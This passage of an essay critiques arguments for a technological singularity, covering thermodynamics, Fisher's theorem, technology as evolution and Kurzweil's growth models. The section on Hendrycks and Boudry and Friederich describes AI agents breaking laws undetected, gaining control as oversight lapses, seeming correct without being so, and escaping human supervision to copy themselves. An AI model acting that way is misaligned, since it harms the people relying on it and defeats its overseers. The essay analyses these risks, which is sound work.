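Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that two computer experiments by England's group seemed to support his general thesis. One of them simulated a mixture of chemicals. Michael Lässig, a statistical physicist at the University of Cologne, called the chemical study pioneering but thought it too early to say whether the result generalises beyond a small system with one set of rules. He said in *Was the Origin of Life a Fluke?* that explaining the origin of life would also require explaining how information is reproduced.

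England himself has been cautious about the idea. In a 2015 paper, quoted by a commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wrote that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true", and that the reality is more complicated even in principle. He mentioned, for example, that rare histories which dissipate much less than average can greatly affect the calculation.

### From energy use to intelligence

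Even if matter tended to dissipate as much energy as it could, it could do so without intelligence. A wildfire captures free energy, turns it into heat and spreads to wherever there is more fuel. A kilogram of dry wood that burns up in an hour releases energy at about 4,000 watts, while a human brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram. Intelligence can also reduce dissipation, as it does when firefighters put out a forest fire.

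Jezos might appeal to the work of the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports his finding that physical, biological and technological systems have come to sustain ever larger flows of energy per unit of mass. The pattern holds in the cases he compared, but a fire has a far larger flow than a brain, so a large flow is not a sign of intelligence.

The LessWrong essayist uses a tree to make a similar argument. Its leaves catch sunlight, and the tree eventually turns nearly all of that energy into heat. If the tree dies, the same light falls on the soil and turns into heat there. Mercury has no life, but it receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth, because its closeness to the Sun makes up for its smaller size. These comparisons are rough, since a dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but life makes little difference to the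 total.

A defender can reply that intelligence can release energy that nothing else could. Fire cannot release the nuclear energy in uranium, for example, and Jezos expects future civilisations to leave the solar system because most free energy lies beyond it. This is a better argument, but on that scale black holes produce entropy far more effectively than life does. The essayist calculates that *E. coli* would have to double 223 times to match the entropy of all the stars in the observable universe, by which time the colony would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in it. Dropping the bacteria's food into a black hole would produce more entropy than the bacteria could by eating it. England's equation also requires an outside force to do work on the system, and we know of none acting on the observable universe as a whole.

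If the universe had a will to produce entropy, we would serve it best by throwing matter into black holes. Jezos avoids this conclusion by changing the goal partway through his argument. In his early points, matter converts free energy into entropy, but when he comes to the "will of the universe", civilisations convert free energy into "utility". Utility does not appear in England's equations. Jezos added it, presumably because he values it. Whether even a real tendency of nature could give us a duty is a separate question.

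### What Fisher's theorem says

Jezos also appeals to biology. He takes Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to mean that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. He concludes that society should keep its variance high by leaving markets free to experiment.

Fisher's theorem, from 1930, is narrower and concerns additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit because it comes from genes whose effects add up. If half the bacteria in a dish leave 1 descendant each, the other half leave 1.2, and the difference is inherited, the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 in the next generation. The theorem gives this increase as the variance (0.01) divided by the average (1.1). If the second half had left more descendants only because they landed closer to the food, the variance in descendants would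 be the same, but selection would not raise the average.

Genetic variance in fitness isn't always enough for selection to raise average fitness either. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none, who lack its protection, and people with two, who have a serious disease. Once the gene reaches a stable frequency, selection no longer raises the average, because the additive variance is zero even though people still differ genetically in fitness.

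Fisher also counted only the direct effect of selection on gene frequencies, as the population geneticist George Price explained in 1972. If rabbits that are better at finding grass multiply until the grass runs out, average fitness can fall while the theorem remains true. The theorem also does not imply that we should add variance wherever we can. Irradiating a jar of flies increases their variance in fitness, mostly by making many of them ill. A case for free markets needs evidence that the useful experiments outweigh the harmful ones, which Fisher's theorem does not provide.

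### Increasing functional information

In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law that does not depend on how much energy anything dissipates. As quoted in *Biological arrow of time* (2024), it holds that a system's functional information will increase "if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions". *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) traces functional information to a 2003 proposal by the biologist Jack Szostak, which Hazen and colleagues generalised in 2007. It measures how rare success is among all the possible arrangements:

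functional information = −log₂(ω/Ω)

Ω is the number of possible arrangements, and ω is the number that perform the function at least as well as a chosen standard. If one RNA strand in a million can bind a certain molecule, binding it takes about 20 bits of functional information. If only one in a billion can bind it twice as tightly, binding it that tightly takes about 30 bits.

The law is probably true where its condition holds, but partly because the condition already implies most of the conclusion. If we keep the strands that grip best and discard the rest, the ones left will naturally be rare among all possible strands. The law does not specify which function selection will favour. The ancestors of tapeworms had guts, but tapeworms have lost them while becoming very good at clinging to the inside of their hosts' guts. That could count as a gain in functional information for clinging,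 but it is not a step toward intelligence.

It is also hard to measure. The protocell study had far too many possible molecules to check one by one, so the researchers worked with a set of 160 strands. And there may be no single scale for ranking whole organisms. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whom *The Beginning and the End* quotes, pointed out in 1999 that if one system can survive situations A, B and C and another can survive C, D and E, neither is simply more complex or fitter than the other. He did think evolution had a preferred direction, toward systems that can cope with more situations, but he warned against mistaking it for "a preordained course".

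*Biological arrow of time* accepts that functional information increases but looks for a deeper explanation in the theory of computation, where systems resolve contradictions by expanding the range of problems they can deal with. This account fits Jezos's view better, because dealing with a wider range of problems sounds like becoming more intelligent. But a system can expand its range without becoming more intelligent, as a microbe does when it evolves a way to digest a new sugar.

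### A bias instead of a guarantee

Jezos can reply that most of these counterexamples don't refute his claim, because he asserts only a "thermodynamic bias" and says that higher intelligence will be "statistically favored". A wildfire or a lifeless planet would then be a single exception to the trend, just as a casino loses many spins of roulette and still makes money over a year.

This is his best answer, and it protects the claim from any single counterexample. But a casino can calculate its advantage, which on a roulette wheel with one zero is about 2.7% of what people bet. Nobody has calculated the corresponding figure for intelligence, or even shown that it is positive, because the other influences in England's equation depend on the detailed chemistry and history of each planet. A weak bias would also leave people free to go against it. The LessWrong essayist argues that someone thrown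 out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if we can choose whether to follow the will of the universe, it can't be a very strong preference.

The bias might also favour intelligence without consciousness. Jezos says we need not worry about such "zombie" intelligences because they would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. But England's equations contain no term for consciousness, and a mindless machine that copied itself efficiently might dissipate more energy than we do.

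A simpler reason to expect intelligence to spread is that clever animals, companies and states often take resources from less clever ones. Jezos makes this argument too, and it may well be right. But it is about competition, and would be just as strong if physics favoured neither higher nor lower entropy.

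## Whether technology continues human evolution

Genes change too slowly to bring about the singularity by the middle of this century, so the directive would have to work through a faster process, usually taken to be technology. Kurzweil told Edge in 2001 that the cutting edge of evolution had moved from biology to one of its products, *Homo sapiens*, and to the things humans make.

### From Butler to Moravec

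The idea that technology continues evolution is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace animals back to a common ancestor. He treated watches as descendants of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and thought some machines had useless parts left over from earlier designs, like the rudimentary organs of animals. Because machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that humans would come to serve machines as horses and dogs serve humans.

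Parts of the letter are plainly a joke, such as the hope of a fertile union between two steam engines. But Butler made two observations that still matter. He wrote that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He also saw that machines could not reproduce without humans and would suffer badly if we died out, so he expected them to treat us kindly. He still ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, we were already slaves.

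In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec argued that our genes produced brains, and brains produced a culture that now includes machines, which do more to maintain it every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture will be able to evolve without us, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover, a phrase he had already used in the subtitle of his 1987 paper *Human Culture*. The phrase comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first living things were clay crystals and that the organic molecules they had helped to form eventually replaced them.

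Moravec, however, thought evolution left us a choice. He described natural selection as blind to the future, but said it had given us, perhaps by accident, some foresight, which we can use to guide evolution if we choose. He argued for using that foresight to produce minds that can see further ahead.

### Metaphor and mechanism

The continuity premise requires human evolution and technological change to share a mechanism. Astronomers say that stars evolve, meaning only that they change in a regular way as they age. Technology obviously evolves in this sense too, but that is no reason to think that the process that produced humans continues in machines.

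The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection in 1970, in terms general enough to apply outside biology. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (differential reproduction). Suppose birds catch pale moths more easily than dark ones. If all the moths are equally pale, the birds can eat half of them without changing the colour of the rest. If the dark moths are dark only because they have soot on their wings, their offspring will be no darker than those of other moths. And if pale moths lay enough extra eggs to make up for their losses, dark moths won't become more common.

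Satisfying these conditions does not mean that selection accounts for most of the change. An equation due to George Price, the population geneticist who explained Fisher's theorem, separates selection from everything else:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is some trait, such as a test score, and z̄ is its average. The number of descendants each individual leaves is w, its average is w̄, and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its descendants. Cov(w, z) measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and E is an average over the parents. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change between parent and offspring.

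Two hypothetical AI models score 40 and 60 on a programming test. Developers base one new model on the weaker and three on the stronger. If each new model scored the same as its parent, the average would rise from 50 to 55, entirely because of selection. But if engineers also make every new model 20 points better than its parent, the average rises to 75, and selection accounts for only 5 points of the 25-point gain.

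Living things depend on selection to adapt because their mutations are not directed toward improvement, whereas engineers can direct the changes they make. A line of machines could therefore meet all of Lewontin's conditions and improve very quickly, even if selection contributed little to the improvement.

### What AI models inherit, and who selects them

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. They can differ in their goals, their picture of the world and how well they plan. They resemble their predecessors because developers adapt existing models or reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some spread more widely than others because customers adopt them or rival companies imitate them. Hendrycks points out that heredity in this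 sense doesn't require reproduction. New web browsers, for example, resembled earlier ones, and Microsoft eventually based its own browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

This seems right, but heredity works differently in AI models than in animals. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that developers can borrow from any lineage, including a competitor's. Studying a model's predecessors may therefore reveal little about its design. Developers can also replace a design outright, whereas evolution mostly has to modify existing ones.

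Inheritance can also fail within a single line of models. A developer can copy a neural network exactly, but further training changes the copy. Erden (2025) explains in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that a network trained on one task and then only on another tends to lose its ability to do the first. Developers can prevent this by mixing in the old training data, but they need more of it as the network learns more tasks. Erden wants AI designers to learn from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in an animal's development produce new forms. Evolution could be a good source of engineering ideas even if AI did not continue it.

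The largest difference is who selects. Developers decide which models to train and release, and buyers decide which ones to pay for. Boudry and Friederich observe that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They think the better comparison is with domestic animals, whose reproduction humans control. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions. But breeders got gentle dogs or fighting dogs depending on which they wanted, and the evolution of dogs did not require any particular breed.

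Butler had already argued that human use takes the place of natural selection among machines. If he was right, we can't treat the evolution of technology as separate from what people want, because their wants are a large part of what drives it. Competition may limit how freely people can choose, but that is an argument about economics.

### The same premise as a warning

Hendrycks accepts that technology continues evolution but draws the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By selfish behaviour he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He gives the example of lions, which kill cubs fathered by rivals without understanding genetics, because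 lions that did so left more descendants.

Hendrycks imagines how selection could act on AI agents in a market. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can also make money illegally, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. As the agents prove useful, people stop checking their work and give them control of money, hiring and the design of new agents. Hendrycks thinks selection could change AI systems very quickly because they could go through many generations in a day, while a human generation takes decades.

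He recommends research on AI safety, withholding legal rights from AI systems for several decades, and cooperation between companies and between states to remove the competitive pressure. He also argues that unrestrained evolution would be bad for the machines, since it could leave them in endless conflict with each other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the main argument and gives making AI harder for humans to interpret as an example of selfish behaviour.

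Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses it for any selection, including breeding, when he shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. But his inference that these systems will be selfish relies on examples such as lions and parasites, which evolved without anyone choosing their traits. A spaniel's genes are "selfish" in his sense, because they spread by making puppies that people like, but this doesn't make spaniels domineering.

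Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection in an appendix, where he replies that developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so there is little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection. But competition does not always favour the same traits. Fierce competition among greyhound breeders produces fast dogs, not disobedient ones. Airlines compete too, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and partly because governments regulate the industry. To show that competition will produce selfish AI, Hendrycks needs evidence about what buyers and regulators reward, which the general theory of evolution can't provide.

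The comparison with dogs is less reassuring than it might seem, though. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that humans can select only "external and visible characters". People bred pugs for flat faces and unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, Hendrycks notes that an AI system can spread by seeming useful. If the people who rate its answers can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, they will reward both, and later models may become more convincing without becoming more correct.

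Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems that deceive the people selecting them, but argue that deception cannot explain where selfishness came from, because a system would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them. This is a good reply to concerns about a scheming machine, but it doesn't address the simpler case where developers keep rewarding a misleading habit because they mistake it for a good one. They also admit that a domesticated AI system need not be safe, since an army might select AI weapons to be as lethal as possible.

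On the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for offering only verbal arguments where biologists and economists would build a model. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose selfish systems leave 10% more copies per generation than others, but developers detect and withdraw some of the selfish ones. If developers catch 5%, selfish systems grow by a factor of about 1.045 per generation relative to the rest, and after 100 generations the ratio of selfish systems to others is about 80 times higher. If developers catch 10%, the factor is 0.99, and selfish systems slowly decline. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions equally well, but the outcome depends on the size of the advantage and the rate of detection, neither of which Hendrycks estimates.

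Both sides agree that if AI systems escaped domestication, natural selection would take over from people, as it does when cats go feral and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could well become selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power over many generations. But they doubt that selection would stay blind for long, because highly intelligent machines might plan their own successors as people now plan AI systems, and their evolution would then depend on their choices.

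### A new kind of individual

Some biologists think that technology might also continue evolution by joining with us. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a few changes in how life stored information or was organised. In many of these, things that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Single cells became the cells of animals, for example, and solitary insects became members of colonies.

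The clearest case is the complex cell. Well over a billion years ago, one microbe took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells. Mitochondria have lost most of their original genes and can't live on their own. A mother's mitochondria reach the next generation only if she has children, so what helps her reproduce generally helps them too. The two lineages now share most of their interests because they reproduce together.

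Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether our growing dependence on AI could bring this about. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also emphasises mergers as a source of complexity in evolution, and he sees AI as part of a larger intelligence that already includes us.

Paul Rainey has since suggested that the comparison with two microbes may be too narrow. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, he argues that a lineage can also produce a new component from within itself. He adds that people might dismiss such a component as a tool until it has become part of a new individual. AI would fit this description better than mitochondria do, because it did not exist before humans made it.

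*When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, sets a stricter test than mutual dependence for whether humans and AI form one individual. Combinations of the two would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation in a way that let selection act on the combination as a whole. Maize can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, and billions of people depend on crops for food, but a farmer and a maize field are not a single organism.

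People who use chatbots don't meet this test. Human–AI pairs vary, since one person may use an AI tutor every day and another may never touch one, but they don't reproduce as pairs. The daughter of a woman who uses an AI tutor inherits her mother's genes but not the tutor, which its developer will probably have replaced by the time the girl starts school. Whether the developer makes another version depends on sales, and hardly at all on how many children its users have. Human–AI pairs might meet the test one day if families passed particular AI systems down to their children, the systems shaped how the children grew up, and some of these combinations left more descendants than others. But this would take human generations, so it could not bring about a singularity by the middle of this century.

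A defender can answer that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted the origin of language as a transition, because it gave humans a new way to pass on information. AI may qualify for the same reason. But language didn't change how humans reproduce, so this kind of transition doesn't require a merger. Counting AI as one also leaves open whether people or machines will control the information passed on.

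A major transition also doesn't have to benefit the parts it combines. The press release on the news service idw quotes the remark that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy". Mitochondria, for example, are very successful by number of copies, but they can no longer live independently. The release adds that whether humans and AI merge will depend less on the technology than on how societies and institutions shape the relationship.

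### Merger, descent and replacement

Technology already affects human evolution in the strict biological sense. After people began to keep dairy animals, gene variants that let adults digest milk spread in several populations. That was an ordinary change in the human gene pool, whereas the singularity would produce new minds. Whether it would continue our evolution depends on whether those minds descend from us, what they inherit, and whether their interests overlap with ours.

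Kurzweil expects us to merge with tiny machines that enter our brains and work alongside our neurons, so that the people who exist after the Singularity will be ourselves with greater powers. At first, such a person would have all three links. But Kurzweil also says that biological intelligence is fixed while machine intelligence grows exponentially, and that the two will be equal around 2030. If the machine part then doubled every year, the biological part would make up about 0.1% of the total after ten years and a millionth after twenty. The person might still feel like the same person, as an adult feels continuous with the child she used to be. But almost all the thinking would happen in the machinery, and the merger would be hard to distinguish from machines gradually succeeding humans.

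Kurzweil expects people who refuse enhancement to experience the machines as "transcendent servants" that meet all their needs with a tiny fraction of the machines' mental output. For those people, the Singularity would mean living beside a more capable civilisation and relying on its goodwill, rather than merging with it.

Moravec's "mind children" would have no human genes, so they would descend from us only as a windmill descends from its builder. A better reason to call them children is that they would inherit our culture. This has some merit, since AI models that learn from human writing acquire our languages, much of our knowledge and some of our habits. But a culture can outlive the people it came from. Billions of people now use the Latin alphabet, which descends from the Etruscan one, though nobody has spoken Etruscan for nearly two thousand years. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's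 review of Moravec's book, compared the change to a new division of the tree of life, deeper than the one between plants and animals. The human branch might end after such a division while the new one grew, and Moravec himself described a world in which our artificial progeny had "usurped" the human race.

If machines simply replaced humans, even the cultural link between them could be missing. The machines might learn mainly from simulations and from each other, keep only the parts of human culture that were useful to them, and take over because they were better at getting resources. Humans would still have made them, but if that alone made them the next stage of human evolution, then a laboratory that accidentally released a lethal artificial virus would also have advanced human evolution.

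Cultural inheritance does not guarantee shared interests either, since people who speak the same language can be bitter enemies. Butler thought that the interests of humans and machines were inseparable because machines needed us to reproduce, but Moravec's takeover begins when they no longer do. Hendrycks thinks that humans would have little to offer advanced AI systems, so any lasting partnership would need artificial support. Butler compared humans to horses, which he thought people treated kindly on the whole. People often did while they needed horses, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, after farmers had bought tractors.

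## How Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns works, and where it fails

Even if technology continues human evolution, it could take a million years to produce minds greater than ours. Kurzweil expects them within decades because of his law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives equations for the law and dated predictions, so we can check his reasoning and compare his predictions with what happened.

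### Tools that make better tools

The law describes a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil thinks biology worked the same way. DNA gave early life a reliable record of successful designs. Once the basic animal body plans had appeared, over 500 million years ago, organs such as the brain could evolve faster. He adds that technology has a second feedback loop. As computers become more useful for their price, people spend more on improving them, so the growth rate itself rises.

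Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. He predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, would end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology nears its limit, engineers switch to another that can still improve. He counts four switches in computing, from electromechanical calculators to relay machines, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. He also plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

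Four successful switches from one technology to another do not guarantee a fifth. Passenger planes became much faster when airlines replaced propellers with jets, and Concorde was faster still. But Concorde retired in 2003, and today's airliners fly about as fast as those of the 1960s. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

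Kurzweil had already answered the general objection in 2001. Rabbits in Australia stop multiplying when they run out of food and space, he wrote, but an evolutionary process has almost unlimited resources, namely the tools it has already produced and the variety of its surroundings. He thought computing would not approach its physical limits for at least a century. But growth can stop far short of the physical limits, even if he is right about where they lie. Concorde flew far below the greatest speed physics allows, and airlines gave it up largely because it cost too much to fly.

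In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil extends the pattern to the whole history of the universe. Atoms hold information in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and the designs of hardware and software in the fourth. The Singularity begins the fifth epoch, in which technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward and reorganises matter and energy for computation until "the universe wakes up".

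The first four epochs describe the past, and each depended on the one before. This dependence explains only their order. Builders must put up walls before they can add a roof, but the roof won't necessarily take less time. Kurzweil needs separate support for his claim that everything speeds up, and he looks for it in a mathematical model, lists of historical milestones and measurements of computing speed.

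### The equations behind the law

Kurzweil's model has three main quantities. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. His first assumption is that speed is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁W

His second is that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to speed:

W = C₂ ∫₀ᵗ V dt

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Taken literally, the second equation makes knowledge zero at the start, and with no knowledge there are no computers to produce any, so it stays at zero for ever. The model therefore needs a third assumption, which Kurzweil leaves out, that people begin with some knowledge W₀. Then dW/dt = kW, where k = C₁C₂, and the solution is exponential growth:

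W = W₀eᵏᵗ

If k is 0.35 a year, knowledge and speed both double about every two years.

To explain why the doubling time had shortened, Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by speed. If we measure N relative to its starting level, dW/dt = k·exp(gt)·W, and the solution is

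W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, because the growth rate, k·exp(gt), itself grows exponentially. With k at 0.35 and spending rising by 5% a year, the doubling time falls from two years to about nine months within two decades. Kurzweil's assumptions do lead to this result, but he made a slip in solving the equation. The formula he printed simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage.

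The second assumption is a more serious problem because it means a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, whereas research often gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries. We can allow for this by writing dW/dt = kWᵖ, where p measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. Suppose W starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so knowledge initially grows at 10% a year whatever p is. If p is ½, knowledge multiplies about 12 times in 50 years, and its percentage growth rate falls over time. If p is 1, it multiplies about 148 times. If p is 2, knowledge becomes infinite after ten years.

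Kurzweil assumes that p is exactly 1. Steady exponential growth in computing doesn't prove him right, because a model in which p is ½ also produces exponential growth in the long run if spending rises exponentially. The growth would then depend on people's willingness to keep spending more.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Exponential growth stays finite at every date, but when p is 2, growth is hyperbolic, as in y = 1/(T − t), and each doubling takes half the time remaining before date T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, and y has no finite value at T.

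Kurzweil's stated rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He wrote in 2005 that the twentieth century had achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, that another 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and that the same amount again would take 7. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd" if taken literally. If each period were half as long as the last, the sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would never pass 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate instead doubles every decade, the periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit, so progress is finite at every date.

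The American historian Henry Adams predicted something closer to a true singularity. Fisher and Severini recount that he derived a "law of acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal output. In 1909 he extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Adams supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous phase. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the next would last about 17 years and the one after that about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would last 20 and 4.5 years, and the limit would come in 2025.

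Both dates have passed without thought reaching a limit. The rule couldn't have been a law of nature anyway, because its results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, which gives 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or 5 years. If coal output had gone on doubling every ten years after 1900, it would have been about 4,000 times as high by 2020, but it was only about ten times as high.

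Another forecast had much better data behind it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. In many species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans differ because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may control its environment better and grow faster. If growth per person rises roughly in proportion to population, total growth rises roughly with the square of population, which makes p about 2.

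The formula becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since the stated uncertainty was 5.5 years either way, but the formula fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so each new century of data seemed to confirm the forecast.

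At the start of 2020, the formula has 6.87 years left, and 6.87 to the power 0.99 is about 6.74, so N is about 26.6 billion. The actual population was about 7.8 billion. For early October 2026, the formula gives well over a trillion, compared with an actual population of about 8.3 billion.

Von Foerster did not believe that the population would literally become infinite, as Time magazine reported in 1960. He and his colleagues wanted governments to find ways to reduce families to just over two children. The growth rate then fell without a worldwide famine, mainly because people had fewer children, as the Albanian fact-checkers Faktoje (2024) point out.

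The slowdown took a long time to show in the total population because in the 1960s the population had grown faster than the formula required. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. By then the formula required growth of about 3% a year, while the actual rate was about half that and falling. A quantity can therefore stay close to a hyperbola for decades after the process that produced it has begun to fail.

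### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's evidence that all of evolution accelerates comes mainly from lists of major events. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On two logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the number of years by ten, the points fall close to a straight line from the first life to the World Wide Web.

One of his charts uses 27 milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, the S-curve specialist. Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed these milestones and found that their acceleration is not exponential. If y is the number of milestones per year at time t, the best simple fit is a hyperbola:

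y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

This gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and one per century around 1829. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives almost the same formula, which reaches infinity in 2027. Modis and Panov used entirely different sources and mostly chose different events, so Korotayev concludes that they found a real regularity in the evolution of complexity.

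A simpler explanation for their agreement may be that people know more about recent history than about the distant past. Suppose someone lists events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the rate of events is 2 divided by that age. This is nearly Korotayev's formula, except that the rate becomes infinite when the person writes the list, not a few decades later. Two people may independently space events in roughly this way because they look back from the same present.

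Modis's list has other signs of hindsight. It gives the first orangutan the same weight as the first multicellular life. All 19 milestones after the first primates concern apes or humans, although beetles, grasses and bacteria went on evolving too. The precise date of the singularity also depends almost entirely on the last few entries, since moving that date by 30 years does not noticeably change the rate for events millions of years ago. Korotayev reports that Panov's own calculation gave 2004, while Sergey Grinchenko, working from another list, got 1981.

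Kurzweil anticipated the charge of hindsight. He combined fifteen lists, including those from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in all of them. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove a bias that all fifteen lists share. He could also reply that some of the acceleration is obviously real, because more changed between 1800 and 2000 than between 1000 and 1200, and few historians would disagree. But much faster change in the last two centuries does not establish a law that also covers the first cells and the dinosaurs.

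Modis himself used the milestones against Kurzweil, arguing in 2012 that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, and that such events were already overdue. This overstates what Kurzweil's stated rule predicts. If the speed of progress doubles every decade, 2025 should have seen about 5.7 years of progress at the 2000 rate, compared with about 20 for the whole twentieth century.

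Korotayev's hyperbola makes a stronger prediction, of about three milestones in the twentieth century and about four from 2000 to 2025. Whether four occurred depends on what counts as a milestone. Someone could name the smartphone, gene editing, cheap solar power and the chatbot, while someone else could say that none of these compares with the origin of agriculture. Without a rule for what counts, neither can refute the formula.

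Korotayev does not expect an explosion around 2029. He compares the date with von Foerster's and thinks it marks a turning point, after which change slows over the long term. He argues that the slowdown began in the 1970s, when population growth stopped following a hyperbolic curve. The comparison shows how such a curve can end, but birth rates can't show whether technology is slowing down. Korotayev also wrote before the rapid AI progress of the 2020s.

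### Looking for the ceiling

If every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, as Modis maintains, the practical question is when. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

X(t) = M / (1 + exp[−α(t − t₀)])

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The growth rate is proportional to both the current size and the fraction of the ceiling that remains. Early on, almost all of the ceiling remains, so the curve looks exponential. The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every period.

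| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five periods, a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference between a ceiling of a thousand, a ceiling of a million and no ceiling. After fifteen, the curve with a ceiling of a thousand has almost stopped rising, while the one with a ceiling of a million is still close to the exponential. Kurzweil therefore can't use early data to show that growth will continue, nor can Modis use them to show where it will stop.

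Modis thinks we can estimate the ceiling from a technology's effect on society. He argues that nothing has a serious impact until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling remains vulnerable until it reaches about a tenth of the full-grown tree's height. In his examples of American oil production, transistors and world population, the growth that people found dramatic began at 7 to 13% of the ceiling, which left room for at most a fourteenfold increase. But he could calculate those percentages only after estimating the ceilings, and his estimate for transistors was still a guess.

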